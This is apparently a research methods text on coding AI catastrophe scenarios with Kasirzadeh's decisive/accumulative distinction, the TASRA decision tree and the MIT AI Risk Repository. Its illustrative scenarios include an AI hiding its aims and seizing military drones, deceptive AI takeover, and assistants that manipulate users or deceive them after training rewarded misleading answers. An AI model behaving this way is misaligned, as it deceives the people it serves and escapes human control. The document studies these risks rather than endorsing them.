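A coder can record how many causes the catastrophe has, such as one in the paperclip maximizer scenario and many in MISTER. Splitting one cause into several would inflate the count, so a coder might treat two causes as separate only if each could have occurred without the other.

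**Does the scenario end with a single triggering event?** The answer is yes under both the sudden and the cumulative hypotheses, so coders can't use this question to tell them apart. They can use it to identify scenarios that fit neither hypothesis, such as the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where humans lose influence without any sudden break.

**Do AI systems intend the harm?** The paperclip maximizer kills people deliberately, but only as a means to its goal. In MISTER, much of the early harm comes from people who misuse AI. Kasirzadeh calls the final cyberattack AI-driven and orchestrated, which leaves open whether a person or an AI system planned it.

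A story can easily mix the answers. Suppose that over fifteen years the world's hospitals, ports and ministries replace their staff with AI systems from several companies. Wages fall, skills fade, and blackouts last longer each year because fewer people know how to run a power grid by hand. One of the systems has been hiding its aims. One night it locks officials out, takes command of the military's drones and is in charge by morning. This story resembles the accumulative hypothesis in its speed and number of causes, and the decisive hypothesis in its intent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, describes a similar first stage, in which humans or AI systems slowly bring society to a "state of vulnerability".

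A catastrophe could also be fast and have many causes, without any AI intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how trading algorithms reacted to one another in the flash crash of 2010 and wiped a trillion dollars off the market in minutes. A much larger crash of this kind could be such a catastrophe.

| Story | Speed of harm | Causes | Single final trigger | AI intends the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
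| Paperclip maximizer | Fast | One | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect storm MISTER | Slow | Several | Yes | Not stated |
| Slow dependence, then a seizure of power | Slow | Several | Yes | Yes |
| A much larger flash crash | Fast | Several | Yes | No |

Four questions with two levels each give 2⁴ = 16 cells. The decisive hypothesis in its typical form is fast-one-yes-yes, and the accumulative hypothesis in its typical form is slow-several-yes-no. A coder who has only the labels "decisive" and "accumulative" must assign scenarios in the other 14 cells to one or the other.

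### A decision rule and its failures

Some studies will still need a single code, perhaps to compare their results with earlier ones. The presence of a trigger can't decide it, but what the trigger could have done without the build-up might. A coder could apply these steps:

1. Find the final event, meaning the last one before recovery becomes impossible. If the text has none, code "no trigger" and stop.
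2. Suppose that the final event happened but the earlier harms had not, with AI systems just as capable and as widely connected. If the catastrophe would still have followed, code "decisive".
3. If it would not have followed, code "accumulative".
4. If the text gives no basis for an answer, code "not stated".

Without the condition about capable and connected AI systems, nearly every story would count as accumulative, because every AI takeover needs some preparation. Even in the paperclip maximizer story, people must first build the AI and give it access to factories.

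Under this rule, the paperclip maximizer is decisive. MISTER is accumulative, because Kasirzadeh blames the failed response on distrust and weak markets that existed before the attack. The dependence story is accumulative if experienced staff could have taken back the ports and power grids, and decisive if the AI would have won anyway. The story doesn't include this detail, so the right code is "not stated".

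The rule fails in several ways. In MISTER, the cyberattack is the culmination of growing security threats, so the coder has to imagine the attack without the conditions that produced it. Coders may also disagree about which event is the final one. A coder who chooses the wars that follow the blackouts, and thinks such wars could ruin even a healthy society, will code the same scenario as decisive. Where an author names a tipping point, as Kasirzadeh does, the coder should use it. Few authors say what would have happened otherwise, so coders will tend to rely on their own views of how robust societies are, and those who think civilization is fragile will code more catastrophes as decisive.

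Two papers published in August 2025 use "decisive" and "accumulative" in conflicting ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Kasirzadeh for the terms but calls a failure decisive when it has a clear triggering event, even if the underlying vulnerability built up beforehand. By that standard MISTER, her own example of an accumulative catastrophe, is decisive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* keeps her meaning and defines accumulative loss of control as a build-up that ends in a critical event. A researcher who pooled codes from the two papers would be counting the same kind of scenario as decisive in one and accumulative in the other.

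It is therefore safer to record the four answers first, then derive the label from them and the answer to step 2. Anyone who prefers the trigger rule can then recode the collection without rereading it.

### Existential risk or risk factor?

Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. One is that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilization, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it gives little support to the idea that the damage would be permanent.

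The objection is about permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts a gradual loss of human agency as existential only if it is permanent and unrecoverable. Severe disruption doesn't establish permanence. Kasirzadeh describes recovery in MISTER as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, which is weaker than saying that the collapse is irreversible. She also allows a weaker reading of her hypothesis, as a claim about catastrophic rather than existential risk.

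A coder can record permanence as a separate variable if the data support it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* plots 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, but it uses the same estimate of economic damage for both, so its graph cannot show a disaster as both severe and brief.

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it encourages a fuller understanding of how AI affects society. That may be true, but a fuller understanding won't necessarily yield a forecast, and she doesn't quantify the threshold at which disruptions become critical. The objection matters less for coding, because the reader only has to identify what an author described.

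Ord's older concept of an "existential risk factor" describes the same harms and poses a different challenge. A risk factor may not be an existential risk itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push countries to build or use worse weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts the term and proposes that AI already acts as a risk factor through its effects on power and information.

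Suppose AI-generated disinformation destroys trust in doctors and governments, and then a natural pandemic causes a collapse from which nobody recovers. For Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, the pandemic is the existential risk and AI is a risk factor. Kasirzadeh's definition doesn't require AI to cause the final trigger, and she expects outside events to add to the strain, so this could count as an accumulative AI catastrophe. The two descriptions fit the same events but attribute the catastrophe to different causes, which affects any count of existential risks "from AI". A coder can avoid taking sides by recording whether AI caused the build-up, the trigger or both.

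### A society that fights back

The most detailed criticism of the accumulative story comes from Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback loops in Kasirzadeh's scenario only ever make matters worse. In that scenario, people watch society slide towards disaster without organizing to stop it. Jedlička finds the same weakness in the gradual disempowerment scenario and calls both accounts technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the main force and society as what it acts on.

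History gives some reason to expect resistance. English textile workers rebelled against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform global decline less likely. Jedlička thinks a gradual path could continue for years until a revolt or revolution interrupts it, and that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could set off such an upheaval. He calls this a "social singularity".

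The criticism is mostly fair. MISTER does include protests and riots, but they only add to the damage. In a footnote to one version of the paper, Kasirzadeh says that balancing feedback may eventually fail to contain the crisis. But Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order. He also offers no procedure for building scenarios from his mechanisms. His argument gives us reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but he doesn't estimate how much less.

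It does suggest another variable, which would record whether anyone resists and whether they succeed. If a revolt stops the build-up in time, the story has no existential catastrophe and belongs under neither of Kasirzadeh's levels, even if its first ten years match MISTER exactly.

### Accumulation without a collapse

Some later work keeps Kasirzadeh's distinction largely intact. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses it to argue that a published model of how humanity might survive AI needs a wider range of mechanisms. Other work revises the distinction by giving a different account of what accumulates.

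Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use "accumulative" for harms that develop through repeated use of AI, even if they never end in a collapse. Their main example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps confirming them. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate and stress that repeated use can also help people.

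They also describe events and trajectories as "not mutually exclusive categories", because a trajectory can contain recognizable incidents and its effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. This is a good reason not to code the two as levels of one variable. Counting the incidents is not enough either, because their order can matter. For example, a request for personal details is more persuasive after trust has grown.

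Li and colleagues' version of accumulative risk needs a different unit of coding from Kasirzadeh's. Kasirzadeh's unit is a path that ends in the collapse of civilization, whereas Li and colleagues study the history of one person's or institution's use of AI. Coding both as "accumulative" would give a lonely user's year of conversations the same code as a blackout across three continents.

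## Coding who is responsible: the TASRA decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", sorts risks by who is accountable for them, which coding a catastrophe's timing does not record. Critch and Russell ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

### Five questions and six types

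The tree applies when AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a society. Harm to individuals counts once it is widespread enough. The coder then answers up to five yes-or-no questions and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
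| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If all five answers are yes, the harm belongs to the sixth type, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell illustrate the first four types with short stories. In the story for diffusion of responsibility, employers and police use a free algorithm that predicts who will be arrested, so the people it flags can't find work, turn to theft and confirm the prediction. The Production Web is another story of this type. For "bigger than expected", a company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks onto the internet, where people reuse it to stir up hatred. For "worse than expected", an email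 assistant gets more positive feedback when it makes its users nervous, and over several years much of the population becomes anxious and easily offended. For willful indifference, a company called X-corp grows because its software causes users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. The company carries on despite complaints from its own staff.

TASRA includes no stories for its two types of weaponization. For criminal weaponization, Critch and Russell suggest that someone could adapt delivery-drone software to pilot drones carrying explosives. For state weaponization, they worry that drone battles meant to spare soldiers could escalate into mass killing.

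TASRA classifies risks by accountability partly because this helps with finding remedies. Diffuse harms call for an institution that can monitor interactions among many companies' systems. Indifference like X-corp's calls for outside audits, which require AI systems that people can interpret. The paper also proposes cryptographic methods that would make it harder for criminals to remove a safety check from released software.

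### What the tree takes from fault tree analysis

Safety engineers use fault trees to trace an undesired event, such as the failure of a rocket's main engine, back through its possible causes. Critch and Russell borrow the principle that if the branches at every node are logically exhaustive, the leaves must cover every case.

Any harm that meets the starting condition either has a unified group of creators or doesn't. If it does, those creators either expected a major impact or didn't, and so on down the tree. Each answer leads down a single branch, so every harm reaches exactly one leaf. TASRA's six types are therefore exhaustive and mutually exclusive, unlike most lists of AI risks.

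Engineers usually don't claim that their fault trees are exhaustive. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that a fault tree doesn't model all possible causes of failure and includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. But a fault tree can show several faults combining, in parallel or in sequence, to produce the undesired event. TASRA's tree is exhaustive, but it sends each harm down one path and so can't show these combinations.

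In a forum post announcing the paper, Critch said he hoped it would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. In the paper, however, he and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. An exhaustive taxonomy may do neither. For example, sorting harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but be useless.

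TASRA also describes diffusion of responsibility as a hedge, in case the other five types are not exhaustive. Those five all depend on what the creators expected or intended, and when many AI systems built for different purposes interact, there may be no shared intention. TASRA calls Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy non-exhaustive because it presumes one. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore partly a residual category, although its name suggests a specific kind of failure. An author's not mentioning who built the AI isn't enough reason to use this category, because the unnamed creator may still be a single company.

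Stopping at the first "no" also discards a lot of information. Five yes-or-no questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers, and the tree reduces them to six types:

| Type | Combinations of answers it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | 16 |
| Bigger than expected | 8 |
| Worse than expected | 4 |
| Willful indifference | 2 |
| Criminal weaponization | 1 |
| State weaponization | 1 |

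Some of the 32 combinations of answers make little sense, but others are realistic. Suppose a man writes a program to harass his former wife and expects it to have no wider effect. The program spreads, and millions of people use it on one another. Someone coding this scenario stops at the second question, records "bigger than expected" and never reaches the question about intent to harm.

### Who counts as a creator?

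All five questions concern the AI's creators, but other people often do the damage. In Critch and Russell's delivery drone example, the original developers wanted to deliver parcels, so a coder who asks about them would answer "no" to the fourth question at the latest and never reach criminal weaponization. The example fits that type only if the criminals who altered the software count as its creators.

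The choice of creator changes the code for most stories about misuse. In scenario A, which is invented, terrorists design a pathogen with an AI model. If the terrorists are the creators, the code is criminal weaponization. If the creator is the company that trained the model, the code is probably "worse than expected" or willful indifference, depending on whether the company foresaw the danger.

The arrest-prediction story has a similar problem. Scientists develop the algorithm, and if they are one team, they are a unified group of creators, but the algorithm's use by employers and police is diffuse. Critch and Russell remark that the story also shows how an AI's reach can grow far beyond what its creators likely intended, which comes close to giving the story a second code. A coder could avoid much of this trouble by going through the tree twice, once for the people who built the AI and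 once for the people who used or altered it.

TASRA never treats the AI itself as the responsible party. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also sorts risks by who bears primary responsibility, but one of its three categories is for AI systems that behave in unexpected ways, alongside those for humans who misuse AI and for interactions across complex systems. Under TASRA, a coder classifies a takeover by a deceptive AI according to what the AI's developers expected. If they thought it was safe, the takeover is "worse than expected", the same type as the email assistant that made people nervous. That is reasonable for a policymaker deciding which developers to regulate, but it makes the tree a poor choice for comparing takeover stories.

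*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) fills this gap for events that kill all or almost all humans. It separates unintentional from intentional killing, then divides intentional killing by whether the intent lies with states, institutions, individuals or AI. It also counts a killing as intentional if someone meant to kill only a few people and nearly everyone died as a result. TASRA can do the reverse. In the example of the man with the harassment program, its codes leave out the small intended harm because the effects were larger than planned.

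### Finding out what the creators expected

"Bigger than expected", "worse than expected" and willful indifference all cover harms that nobody intended, so a coder must know what the creators foresaw to tell them apart. The first two differ in whether the creators foresaw a major impact of any kind. "Worse than expected" differs from willful indifference in whether they foresaw a substantial risk.

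The coder also has to know when the creators held these beliefs. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, governments use a company's software to negotiate treaties. The software learns to settle small disputes while making the agreements so complex that the governments come to depend on it, and eventually trade declines and wars become more frequent. This story falls under "worse than expected". Critch and Russell say that X-corp's system learns to do much the same thing, but some X-corp employees notice the problem, so the story becomes one of willful indifference. Most products that do harm for long enough will change categories in the same way, because somebody in the company will eventually notice. A coder therefore needs a cutoff, such as the creators' expectations on the day of release.

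Employees may also disagree about the risk. Some of X-corp's staff are worried, an outside audit finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, and readers never learn what the managers believe. A yes-or-no question about what "the creators" expected is logically exhaustive, but it treats a company as having a single expectation.

The third question may be too easy to answer for stories about leading AI companies. *TASRA* opens with the 2023 statement, signed by AI executives among others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If coders treat signing it as expecting a substantial risk, they will classify almost every unintended disaster at those executives' companies as willful indifference, and "worse than expected" will apply mainly to companies that never warned anyone. It would be strange to penalize candor in this way. A better rule is to count only expectations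 about the particular system that did the harm.

Authors often leave these expectations out. The closest available count comes from Slattery and colleagues, whose AI Risk Repository had grown to 74 documents by March 2026. They coded intent only as authors presented it, and put 30% of the risks under "other" because the intent was unclear or the risk could be either intentional or unintentional. This figure is only a rough guide, since they coded risk categories, not scenarios. It may also understate how often expectations are missing, because an author can make clear that a harm was accidental without saying what anyone foresaw.

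Of the 74 documents in the Repository, 67 have at least one risk under "other" for intent. TASRA has none, as expected, since the definition of each of its types includes intent. The stories are less clear. Critch and Russell never state what the treaty software's makers expected, so a reader has to infer it from the heading above the story.

Critch and Tsimerman's five scenarios are a harder test because they were not written to fit TASRA's questions. None of them states outright whether the AI's makers expected it to pose a substantial risk to society. In the closest one, most people believe that narrow AI systems have no goals of their own, but this describes the public's view, not the developers'. Five scenarios are too few for a percentage, but they suggest that a coder will often have to guess the answer to the third question.

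Coders can avoid guessing by following the coding instructions in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents. The instructions require them to support every label with the shortest passage that states it, and to record "unknown" where no such passage exists rather than rely on general knowledge. A coder applying this rule to TASRA would stop at the first question that the text doesn't answer and record which one it was. This would add five codes to the six types, from "stopped at question one" to "stopped at question five". For many stories, the coder would stop at the second or third question. If the author makes clear that nobody meant any harm, the coder can still rule out both types of weaponization.

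### Scenarios that pass through several types

A long story can change type as it goes. Consider an invented example, counting anyone who adapts the AI as one of its creators:

| What happens | Type of this stage |
|---|---|
| A university lab publishes a model that writes appeals for small charities, expecting a few hundred users. Millions adopt it, and donors who can't tell honest appeals from fraud stop giving. | Bigger than expected |
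| A company adapts the model into a shopping assistant, expecting it to lift the whole economy. Household debt soars. | Worse than expected |
| The company's economists trace the debt to the assistant, and the company keeps selling it. | Willful indifference |
| A criminal gang retunes a stolen copy to empty pensioners' bank accounts across the country. | Criminal weaponization |
| A government adapts another copy to start a run on a rival country's banks. | State weaponization |

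A coder who classifies the first societal-scale harm will record "bigger than expected", and one who classifies the last will record state weaponization. A coder who considers the whole story may stop at the first question and record diffusion of responsibility, because the lab, the company, the gang and the government all made some version of the AI and no single group is primarily accountable. The 2010 flash crash has the same code, but the trading algorithms in the crash all acted at once. In the invented story, the groups act one after another, and each could have been held accountable for its own part.

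If the story contained only the second and third stages, the coder could not classify it from the first question alone, because one company is accountable throughout. The coder would then have to choose between "worse than expected" and willful indifference.

It is probably best to code each stage separately and keep the stages in order. This changes the unit of coding from the scenario to the stage, so a study should report the totals for both. Otherwise one scenario with five stages will count as much as five scenarios with one stage each.

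Critch and Tsimerman deal with overlap by putting a scenario in the first category it matches. This guarantees a single code, but the order of the categories affects the totals. In their story of omnicide by AI, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept rule by AI and people who reject it, and the AI systems later exterminate the survivors. Since the categories for human killers come before the one for AI, a strict coder could argue for one of the human categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* allows for such cascades, as when misuse of an AI leads to misalignment, but still sorts risks by primary responsibility.

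### What the tree does not record

TASRA has no variable for speed, severity, reversibility or capability, so its own examples vary widely within a type. It classifies both the flash crash, which took minutes and whose damage people were able to reverse, and the Production Web, which unfolds over years and becomes irreversible, as diffusion of responsibility. "Worse than expected" covers both a population that has become anxious about email and one that is fighting more wars. A single type can also cover AI ranging from a program that trades shares to a network of companies that runs without humans.

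Researchers could add these variables without changing the tree. Critch and Tsimerman in effect hold severity constant by considering only omnicide, but this also excludes extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody is killed.

Outcomes without harm are harder to add because the tree's starting condition excludes them. If a dozen companies build AI systems that interact in ways nobody planned and everyone is better off, the tree leaves that scenario out, however diffuse the responsibility for it. Engineers can represent the absence of a failure with a success tree, which Stamatelatos and colleagues describe as the logical complement of a fault tree. It shows how to prevent the undesired event. A success tree for TASRA would cover every future without societal-scale harm from AI, but only as ways of avoiding that harm. It would not distinguish a future in which AI cures most diseases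 from one in which nobody builds AI.

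## Coding entity, intent and timing: the MIT AI Risk Repository

A coder can apply TASRA's tree only if an author explains who built the AI and what they expected of it. Most writers on AI risk provide much less, often just a heading and a sentence of explanation. Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository from such material. They coded each entry by entity (what causes the risk), intent (whether the outcome is expected) and timing (when it occurs), and they call this scheme the Causal Taxonomy. A separate Domain Taxonomy sorts the same risks by type of harm.

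The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the database, now also uses the scheme's categories to classify AI incidents and government policies.

### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose the most suitable published scheme, code with it until they find items that don't fit, and then revise it. For causes, they chose *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, because it was simple, widely cited and had clear enough definitions. Yampolskiy uses timing and cause to classify the ways an AI could become dangerous, and gives each combination a letter.

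| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A | C | E | G |
| After deployment | B | D | F | H |

The first three causes are external to the AI, and the fourth is internal. Someone who designs an AI to be dangerous is on path A. Someone who uses a finished language model to write fake news for political gain is on path B. An AI that becomes dangerous by repeatedly improving itself is on path G or H.

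Yampolskiy's category "On purpose" combines a cause outside the AI with intent. Slattery and colleagues coded the two separately. Their first working version had four levels of cause (internal, external, both, unclear), five of intent (intentional, unintentional, both, environmental, unclear) and four of timing (pre-deployment, post-deployment, both, unclear). These levels combine into 80 cells (4 × 5 × 4), and Yampolskiy's pathways occupy eight of them.

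Making intent a separate variable lets a coder record an AI that does harm in deliberate pursuit of a goal, as the AI does in many takeover stories. Yampolskiy's eight pathways had no distinct place for such an AI. When the team translated his table into the new variables, they classified an AI that becomes dangerous independently as internal and unintentional.

### Three rounds of revision

In the first round, three of the researchers coded a sample of risks and couldn't decide how much "cause" covered, because the cause of a risk seemed to include its intent, its timing and other things. In practice they had mostly been recording the main actor, so they replaced "cause" with "actor" and gave it the levels AI, human, other and ambiguous. They separated "other" from "ambiguous" because a single level for unclear cases had mixed vague descriptions with risks about something other than AI or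 humans, such as aliens, which one of the source papers mentions.

They made two smaller changes in the same round. They renamed "unclear" to "ambiguous" because coders were likely to confuse "unclear" with "unintentional". They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor because coders had used it only to show that there was no actor.

In the second round, two researchers coded another sample and reduced every variable to three levels, two specific ones and "Other". They had found that most of the clearly described risks fit one of the two specific levels, and they thought a smaller scheme would be more efficient.

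The third round was a review by four experts and potential users. One objected that "actor" blurred the difference between agents and tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor, so the team renamed the variable "entity". The team also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found not detailed enough. An expert suggested coding severity and probability as well, but the team left that for later. The final scheme has three variables with three values each, which gives 27 cells.

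| Variable | Named levels | What "Other" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI | Interaction between humans and AI, or a cause that is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional (an expected outcome of pursuing a goal), unintentional (an unexpected one) | Intent that the author does not make clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, post-deployment | Both phases, or no clear time |

In the second round, the coders undid an improvement from the first by merging "other" and "ambiguous" again, along with "both". Two of the invented scenarios, the hospital deaths caused by a manager and an AI agent and the deaths caused by a solar storm, would therefore both be coded "Other" on entity. The coders would have done better to follow GAO's advice and merge levels only after coding.

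Even the solar storm's classification depends on which definition of "Other" a coder reads. In the journal version, Slattery and colleagues define it as human-AI interaction or an ambiguous or unspecified cause, which excludes a solar storm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* website defines it as "some other reason or ambiguous", which includes one.

### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

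The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It had six areas, and the most common risks outside them involved failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and races between developers. The MIT team added a seventh domain and more subdomains. They later separated harmful goals from dangerous capabilities, because an AI system can have either without the other.

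| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% |

These categories overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could belong under misinformation or under malicious actors. The coders chose the single most relevant subdomain for each risk, whereas in the Causal Taxonomy they coded a risk that fit two levels as "Other". Overlap therefore adds to the "Other" counts in the Causal Taxonomy but does not show in the subdomain counts. A reader who compares the two and concludes that causes are less clear than harms may only be seeing this difference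 in coding rules.

The team revised the list of subdomains over time. An earlier version had a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which they later merged into the one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. After the original three rounds, they added a subdomain for risks from interactions between AI systems. Only 7% of the documents in the journal version cover these risks, and 3% cover the welfare and rights of AI systems. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers all of them.

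### Growth without much change

Slattery and colleagues released the first version of the repository in August 2024, with 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. By April 2025 the database had 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and the journal version of March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including TASRA. The team could code 86% of the risks by cause in both later versions.

The proportions barely changed between 2025 and 2026. The share of coded risks attributed to AI rose from 41% to 42%, and the share attributed to humans fell from 39% to 38%. Intentional risks rose from 34% to 35%, while the shares of unintentional (35%), pre-deployment (13%) and post-deployment (62%) risks didn't change. The latest database update listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative is from December 2025, so these figures are still current.

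This stability doesn't show that writers have settled on a view of AI risk, because the database is cumulative and the journal version added only about 90 coded risks, for a total of 1,480. Even if all of the added risks had been attributed to humans, the human share would have risen by only about four percentage points. A real change in how people write about AI could therefore go unnoticed for years. Coding the newly added documents separately would make a trend easier to detect.

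The percentages also depend on how finely each author divided the subject. The database includes both categories and subcategories, so "privacy risks" and a more specific entry about leaking sensitive information can count separately. Authors who publish several related taxonomies count several times. Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 papers are both in the database, and the coders found the same 13 subdomains in each. The figures measure how often risks appear in published lists, which is a reasonable guide to what these authors pay attention to but not to how many distinct dangers there are.

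### Only about half have a named level throughout

In the journal version, most coded risks have a definite code on any one variable, with 20% coded "Other" on entity, 30% on intent and 25% on timing. Fewer have a definite code on all three, because a risk can have a clear cause but no clear timing, or the reverse. The table gives the share of coded risks in each of the 27 cells.

| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
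|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Human | 2% | 3% | under 2% |
| Pre-deployment | AI | under 2% | 2% | under 2% |
| Pre-deployment | Other | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |
| Post-deployment | Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| Post-deployment | AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Post-deployment | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Other | AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Other | Other | under 2% | 2% | 8% |

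Eight cells have a named level on every variable. Seven of them add up to 2 + 3 + 2 + 18 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 48% of the coded risks, and the eighth, for harm that an AI intends before deployment, has less than 2%. So about half of the coded risks have a named level on every variable. That is a little over 40% of all the extracted risks, since 14% of them received no causal codes.

About two-thirds of the risks with a specified entity, intent and timing fall into two cells. One covers people deliberately misusing a deployed AI system, and the other covers a deployed system causing harm that nobody expected. These are the most familiar kinds of AI crime and AI accident, so it makes sense that short descriptions of them are easy to code.

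The "Other" codes also tend to occur together. If they were independent across the three variables, about 1.5% of risks (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25) would be coded "Other" on all three, but 8% are. Some descriptions are vague on all three variables, probably because they are little more than headings.

A small number in a named cell is therefore weak evidence that writers have overlooked something. An AI that acts against its developers before release belongs in the cell for AI, intentional and pre-deployment, which looks almost empty. But another 3% of risks are coded as AI and intentional with "Other" for timing, and some or all of those may belong there too. If they all do, the cell would have between 3% and 5% of risks, about as much as the matching post-deployment cell. The near-tie between AI and humans is uncertain for the same reason. Depending on what the unclear descriptions meant, the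 human share could be from 38% to 58%.

### Where takeover and disempowerment land

The few subdomains that matter most for coding scenarios, such as loss of human agency or AI pursuing its own goals, have some of the highest shares of "Other" in the database. The table uses the April 2025 version and adds three categories of more ordinary harm for comparison.

| Subdomain | "Other" on entity | "Other" on intent | "Other" on timing |
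|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 45% | 45% | 26% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 18% | 36% | 49% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 2% | 17% | 46% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 16% | 53% |
| Power centralization | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| False or misleading information | 7% | 20% | 10% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 15% | 18% | 7% |

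For loss of human agency, 32% of the risks are "Other" on both entity and intent, and only 42% have a named level on both. The subdomain has only 3% of all risks, or roughly 40 entries, so coding a few entries differently would shift these shares noticeably. The pattern still makes sense, because when people gradually come to rely on AI for their decisions, the people choose to delegate and the AI systems decide, so a writer may see no reason to name either as the cause.

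Risks from AI pursuing its own goals are coded differently. The coders attributed 72% of these risks to AI and called half of them intentional, so the entity is usually clear and the intent is clear fairly often. The timing is less clear, because they coded only 31% as post-deployment and 19% as pre-deployment, and the rest as "Other".

Slattery and colleagues' definitions partly explain both results. Loss of human agency covers humans delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, so the cause can be either a human or an AI. The definition of AI pursuing its own goals mentions both bad behavior that humans introduce during design and development and the use of dangerous capabilities to seek power. One could easily happen before deployment and the other after it.

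### Coding the wording as written

The researchers coded each risk "as they were presented by the authors" and tried not to infer what an author might have meant. This is a sensible precaution. Clarke and Martin read distinctions into Joe Carlsmith's report that he hadn't intended, and a coder with 1,700 risks to get through would surely do the same now and then. But the rule makes the codes sensitive to grammar. Consider three ways to describe the same change in a welfare office:

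- "Officials hand decisions about benefits to AI systems" is human on entity.
- "AI systems take decisions about benefits away from officials" is AI.
- "Decisions about benefits pass from officials to AI systems" is probably "Other".

The clearest case in the database is unfair discrimination, a subdomain in which the coders attributed 70% of the risks to AI. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the original authors may have ultimately blamed developers but phrased the risk as something "the model generates". They also point out that reducing many of these "AI" risks requires people to act differently. Humans may therefore be responsible for some of the 42% of risks attributed to AI.

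The second rule codes any risk that fits two levels of a causal variable as "Other". Under timing, one example is the large amount of electricity and cooling water that generative models need during both training and use. "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" is also coded "Other", though the author gives no time for it. The same code therefore covers both a precise description and a vague one.

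This is awkward for scenarios because a scenario is a sequence of events, and the more of them an author describes, the more likely the scenario is to be coded as "Other". If one author writes that a trained AI deceives its users, the timing is post-deployment. If another adds that developers rewarded the AI for misleading answers during training, the timing becomes "Other". If the second author also explains that managers knew about the problem and released the AI anyway, the entity becomes "Other" too.

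In the journal version, Slattery and colleagues say that the "Other" level of entity partly records interactions between people and AI, but that the taxonomies they reviewed rarely gave an explicit theory of such interactions. Much of the 20% is therefore probably ordinary vagueness. A coder adapting the scheme for scenarios could restore the levels removed in the second round, with separate codes for "both", "neither" and "not stated". It would also help to code the origin of the danger separately from the harm. If an AI acquires a bad goal in training and acts on it after release, the origin is pre-deployment and the harm is post-deployment.

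### What counts as intended and as deployed

The definition of "intentional" is broader than the everyday meaning. It covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it seems to include side effects that somebody foresaw and accepted. If a company builds a data center knowing that it will drain a town's wells, the harm is intentional under this definition, even though the company doesn't want the wells to run dry. Yet the coders classified 69% of environmental risks as unintentional, which suggests that they sometimes used the everyday meaning. They may also have had little choice, if the authors they read never said what the companies expected.

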